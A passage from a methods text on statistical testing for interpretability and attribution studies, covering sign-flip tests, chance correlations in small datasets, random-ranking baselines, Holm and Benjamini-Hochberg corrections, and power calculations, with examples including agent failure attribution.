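Comparing five linked networks with five balanced ones without pairing them gives 252 possible assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.008, much lower than with five pairs. However, differences between the data splits then remain in the comparison as noise. Hagemann's test also needs a correction if the groups differ in both size and variance. The linked networks varied more, with an AUROC standard deviation of 0.027 on balanced test pictures, compared with 0.007 for the balanced networks, but no correction is needed because the groups are the same size.

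Sign-flip tests assume symmetry. *Randomization Inference* (2024) describes a general version in which the symmetry only has to hold approximately in large samples. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) shows that flipping the signs of whole clusters' residuals in a regression also requires the clusters to be similar when there are few of them. With many clusters, it is enough that none contains a large share of the data.

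In the economists' setting, large clusters can produce approximate symmetry, because an average over many residents is nearly normal around a common value. Adding images doesn't do this for networks, because each network has its own true score. The tester has to create the symmetry by training the two networks in each pair identically except for the link.

The studies covered so far differ widely in how many trained models they used:

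| Study | Trained models | What the repetition varies |
|---|---|---|
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, sentiment probe | 1 | Only the randomised networks |
| Binder and colleagues, blurred patches | 3 | The choice of network |
| Hooker and colleagues, remove and retrain | 5 for each ranking and share of pixels | The retraining, but not the network that produced the maps |
| Clark and colleagues, watermarks | 25 of each kind | The random start and the data split |

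A claim about a single model can be tested on that model alone. For example, an auditor checking whether a hospital's classifier relies on a tag needs many images but only that classifier. Showing that one attribution method is generally better than another requires several models, and preferably several datasets.

Repeated runs can also fail to vary the inputs that matter. Li and colleagues ran their search with five random seeds, but three of their four types of prompt were fixed. They point out that finding the same heads five times does not test whether the result would hold for new prompts.

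### Chance correlations in the training data

A small training set can make noise look informative. If a feature and a label are independent and normally distributed, their squared correlation in a sample of n examples follows a Beta(1/2, (n − 2)/2) distribution, as *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes. With 20 examples, one noise feature in 1,000 has an absolute correlation with the label above 0.68, so the largest among 1,000 noise features will be roughly that size. With 2,000 examples, it will be roughly 0.07.

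With 20 examples, about 25 of the 1,000 noise features have correlations above 0.5, so a real feature with a correlation of 0.5 would be hard to find among them. Adding features also raises the largest chance correlation, although slowly. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) simulated 60 examples and found that it rose when the number of features went from 800 to 6,400. By the formula above, it should rise from about 0.41 to 0.47.

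A model trained on the 20 examples may well give a large weight to the noise feature that, by chance, correlates most strongly with the outcome. An attribution that highlights this feature correctly identifies what the model depends on. It would be wrong to conclude that the feature is informative, because the correlation will disappear in new data, or that it causes the outcome. An auditor should therefore trust the attribution but not the model, and a biologist looking for genes should discard the finding.

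Models that combine several features can fit noise almost perfectly. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) used data from 90 people to predict the activity of one gene from 47,292 other gene activity measurements. A standard selection method kept 25 of these, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones. For a label of pure noise, they estimated that the best 25 measurements would give a median correlation of 0.995. With three measurements, the correlation for the real label was 0.70, just above 0.69, the level that noise exceeds 10% of the time.

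This benchmark is strict because it assumes a search for the best set of 25 features, which the selection method did not carry out. Fan and colleagues also simulated data in which four of 400 features mattered. With 100 examples, the fit failed to beat the noise benchmark in 40% to 70% of the simulations, depending on how strongly the features were related. With 160 examples, it failed in 3% to 20%. A fit below the benchmark therefore doesn't prove that the selected features are useless, though it is no evidence for them either.

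### A lucky random ranking

Random rankings vary too, so a single one is a poor baseline. Suppose an experimenter plants two features among ten and checks how many of them a method ranks in its top two. There are 45 possible pairs, of which 28 contain neither planted feature. A random top two therefore contains at least one planted feature 38% of the time (17/45) and both 2.2% of the time (1/45).

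If an attribution method finds one of the two features, a tester who compares it with a single random ranking will see it win 62% of the time, because that is how often a random top two contains neither feature. The other 38% of random rankings do at least as well as the method, so its p-value is 0.38, which is too high to count as evidence that the method works.

Averaging over images reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Over 100 images with a new random ranking for each, the average number of planted features found is 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two runs of this random baseline will differ by 0.1 or more about one time in five. A paper that reports one run could therefore make the same method look either clearly or only slightly better than random. Drawing random rankings takes almost no computation, although scoring them can take a lot if every score requires retraining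 a network. The tester should show where the method's score falls in the distribution of random scores.

### Testing many methods and reporting the best

Suppose a researcher tests ten useless attribution methods at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, at least one method will appear to work with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Tests on the same images and models are usually correlated, which lowers this probability. It rises if the researcher also tried several reference values or layers for each method.

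Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false positive. It sorts the m p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure described earlier limits the expected share of false discoveries instead, so it usually finds more results significant. The table applies both to ten invented p-values.

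| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.20 or more | 0.0125 to 0.05 | 0.035 to 0.05 |

Six methods are significant without a correction, five with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and two with Holm's. Holm's is the better choice for someone who will act on a single result, for example by certifying a method for hospital use. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first screening, where a few false positives do little harm.

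Both corrections make the number of random draws more important. With Holm's correction, ten methods need at least 199 random rankings each, or none can pass. In the probe study, if 100 randomised networks were used, Benjamini-Hochberg could accept layers if at least three of the 12 beat every randomised network. With 20 randomised networks, all 12 layers would have to beat every one.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, applied such a correction to a whole audit. They studied methods that attribute failures rather than predictions. When an AI agent fails a multi-step task, the method has to identify the step where it went wrong. Their baseline always picks the first, middle or last step without reading the record of the task. On benchmarks where most agents gave up, picking the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

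They compared 30 pairs of method and benchmark with this baseline. Eight appeared to beat it, with confidence intervals that excluded zero, but only six were significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The other two already had p-values above 0.05 in the permutation test, so the correction removed neither. All six significant pairs used language models to find the first error in a mathematical solution, where a step's position does little to predict the error. None of the methods they ran on agents' records beat the baseline significantly.

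Selection can also favour the baseline. If a tester tries three fixed positions and keeps the one that scores best, that position's score on the same data will be too high. To avoid this, Naagarajan and Streif chose the position on a random half of the records and scored it on the other half.

A researcher who reports the best of several results should compare it with the best of the same number of random rankings. In the example with two planted features among ten, a single random ranking finds both 2.2% of the time, but the best of ten random rankings, the fair baseline for a researcher who tried ten methods, finds both 20% of the time.

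Naagarajan and Streif searched sparse dictionaries for single latents that separate failed runs from successful ones. In four dictionaries with 7,168 to 10,240 latents each, the best latent had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.65. This was no better than the best of an equal number of random directions, although it was above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The probe study could use the same idea to avoid needing 239 randomised networks. For each network, the researchers would put the accuracies of all 12 layers on a common scale and keep only the highest. They would then compare BERT's highest value with those of the randomised networks. This gives one p-value for the claim that at least one layer has learned something, and it can reach 0.048 with only 20 randomised networks.

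### Planning a comparison with enough power

A small study can also miss a real difference. Naagarajan and Streif had only 11 successful runs from their largest agent, and the 95% interval for their detector's AUROC was 0.71 to 0.94. They note that with this sample they could not detect a difference between the largest and smaller agents of less than about 0.12. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating statistical power before training any models.

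Suppose a researcher wants to test whether integrated gradients give a watermark more importance in linked networks than in balanced ones. The researcher will train pairs of networks, one of each kind, on the same photographs and from the same random start. Each pair provides one number, the difference between the two networks' average scores over the test pictures. A reasonable guess for the average difference is 0.17, the gap that Clark and colleagues found on cat pictures with the watermark.

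The calculation also needs the standard deviation of the differences between pairs. The published standard errors measure variation between images, so the researcher would have to estimate this value from a few pilot pairs. The table shows the power of a two-sided t-test at the 5% level for three possible standard deviations.

| Standard deviation of the differences | Power with 5 pairs | Power with 25 pairs | Pairs needed for 80% power |
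|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | over 99% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 98% | 13 |
| 0.4 | 11% | 53% | 46 |

The t-test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, but five pairs are too few to check this. A sign-flip test avoids this assumption but needs at least six pairs to reach significance.

If the standard deviation is 0.2, a study with five pairs will miss the difference more than two-thirds of the time, and testing more pictures will not help once each network's average is precise. If the researcher tests five attribution methods with Holm's correction, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.01. To have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold with a given method, the researcher needs 20 pairs instead of 13.

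Testing the networks directly requires far fewer of them. On balanced test pictures, the AUROC gap between the two kinds of network is about five times the typical standard deviation between networks, so three networks of each kind would almost always be enough to detect it.
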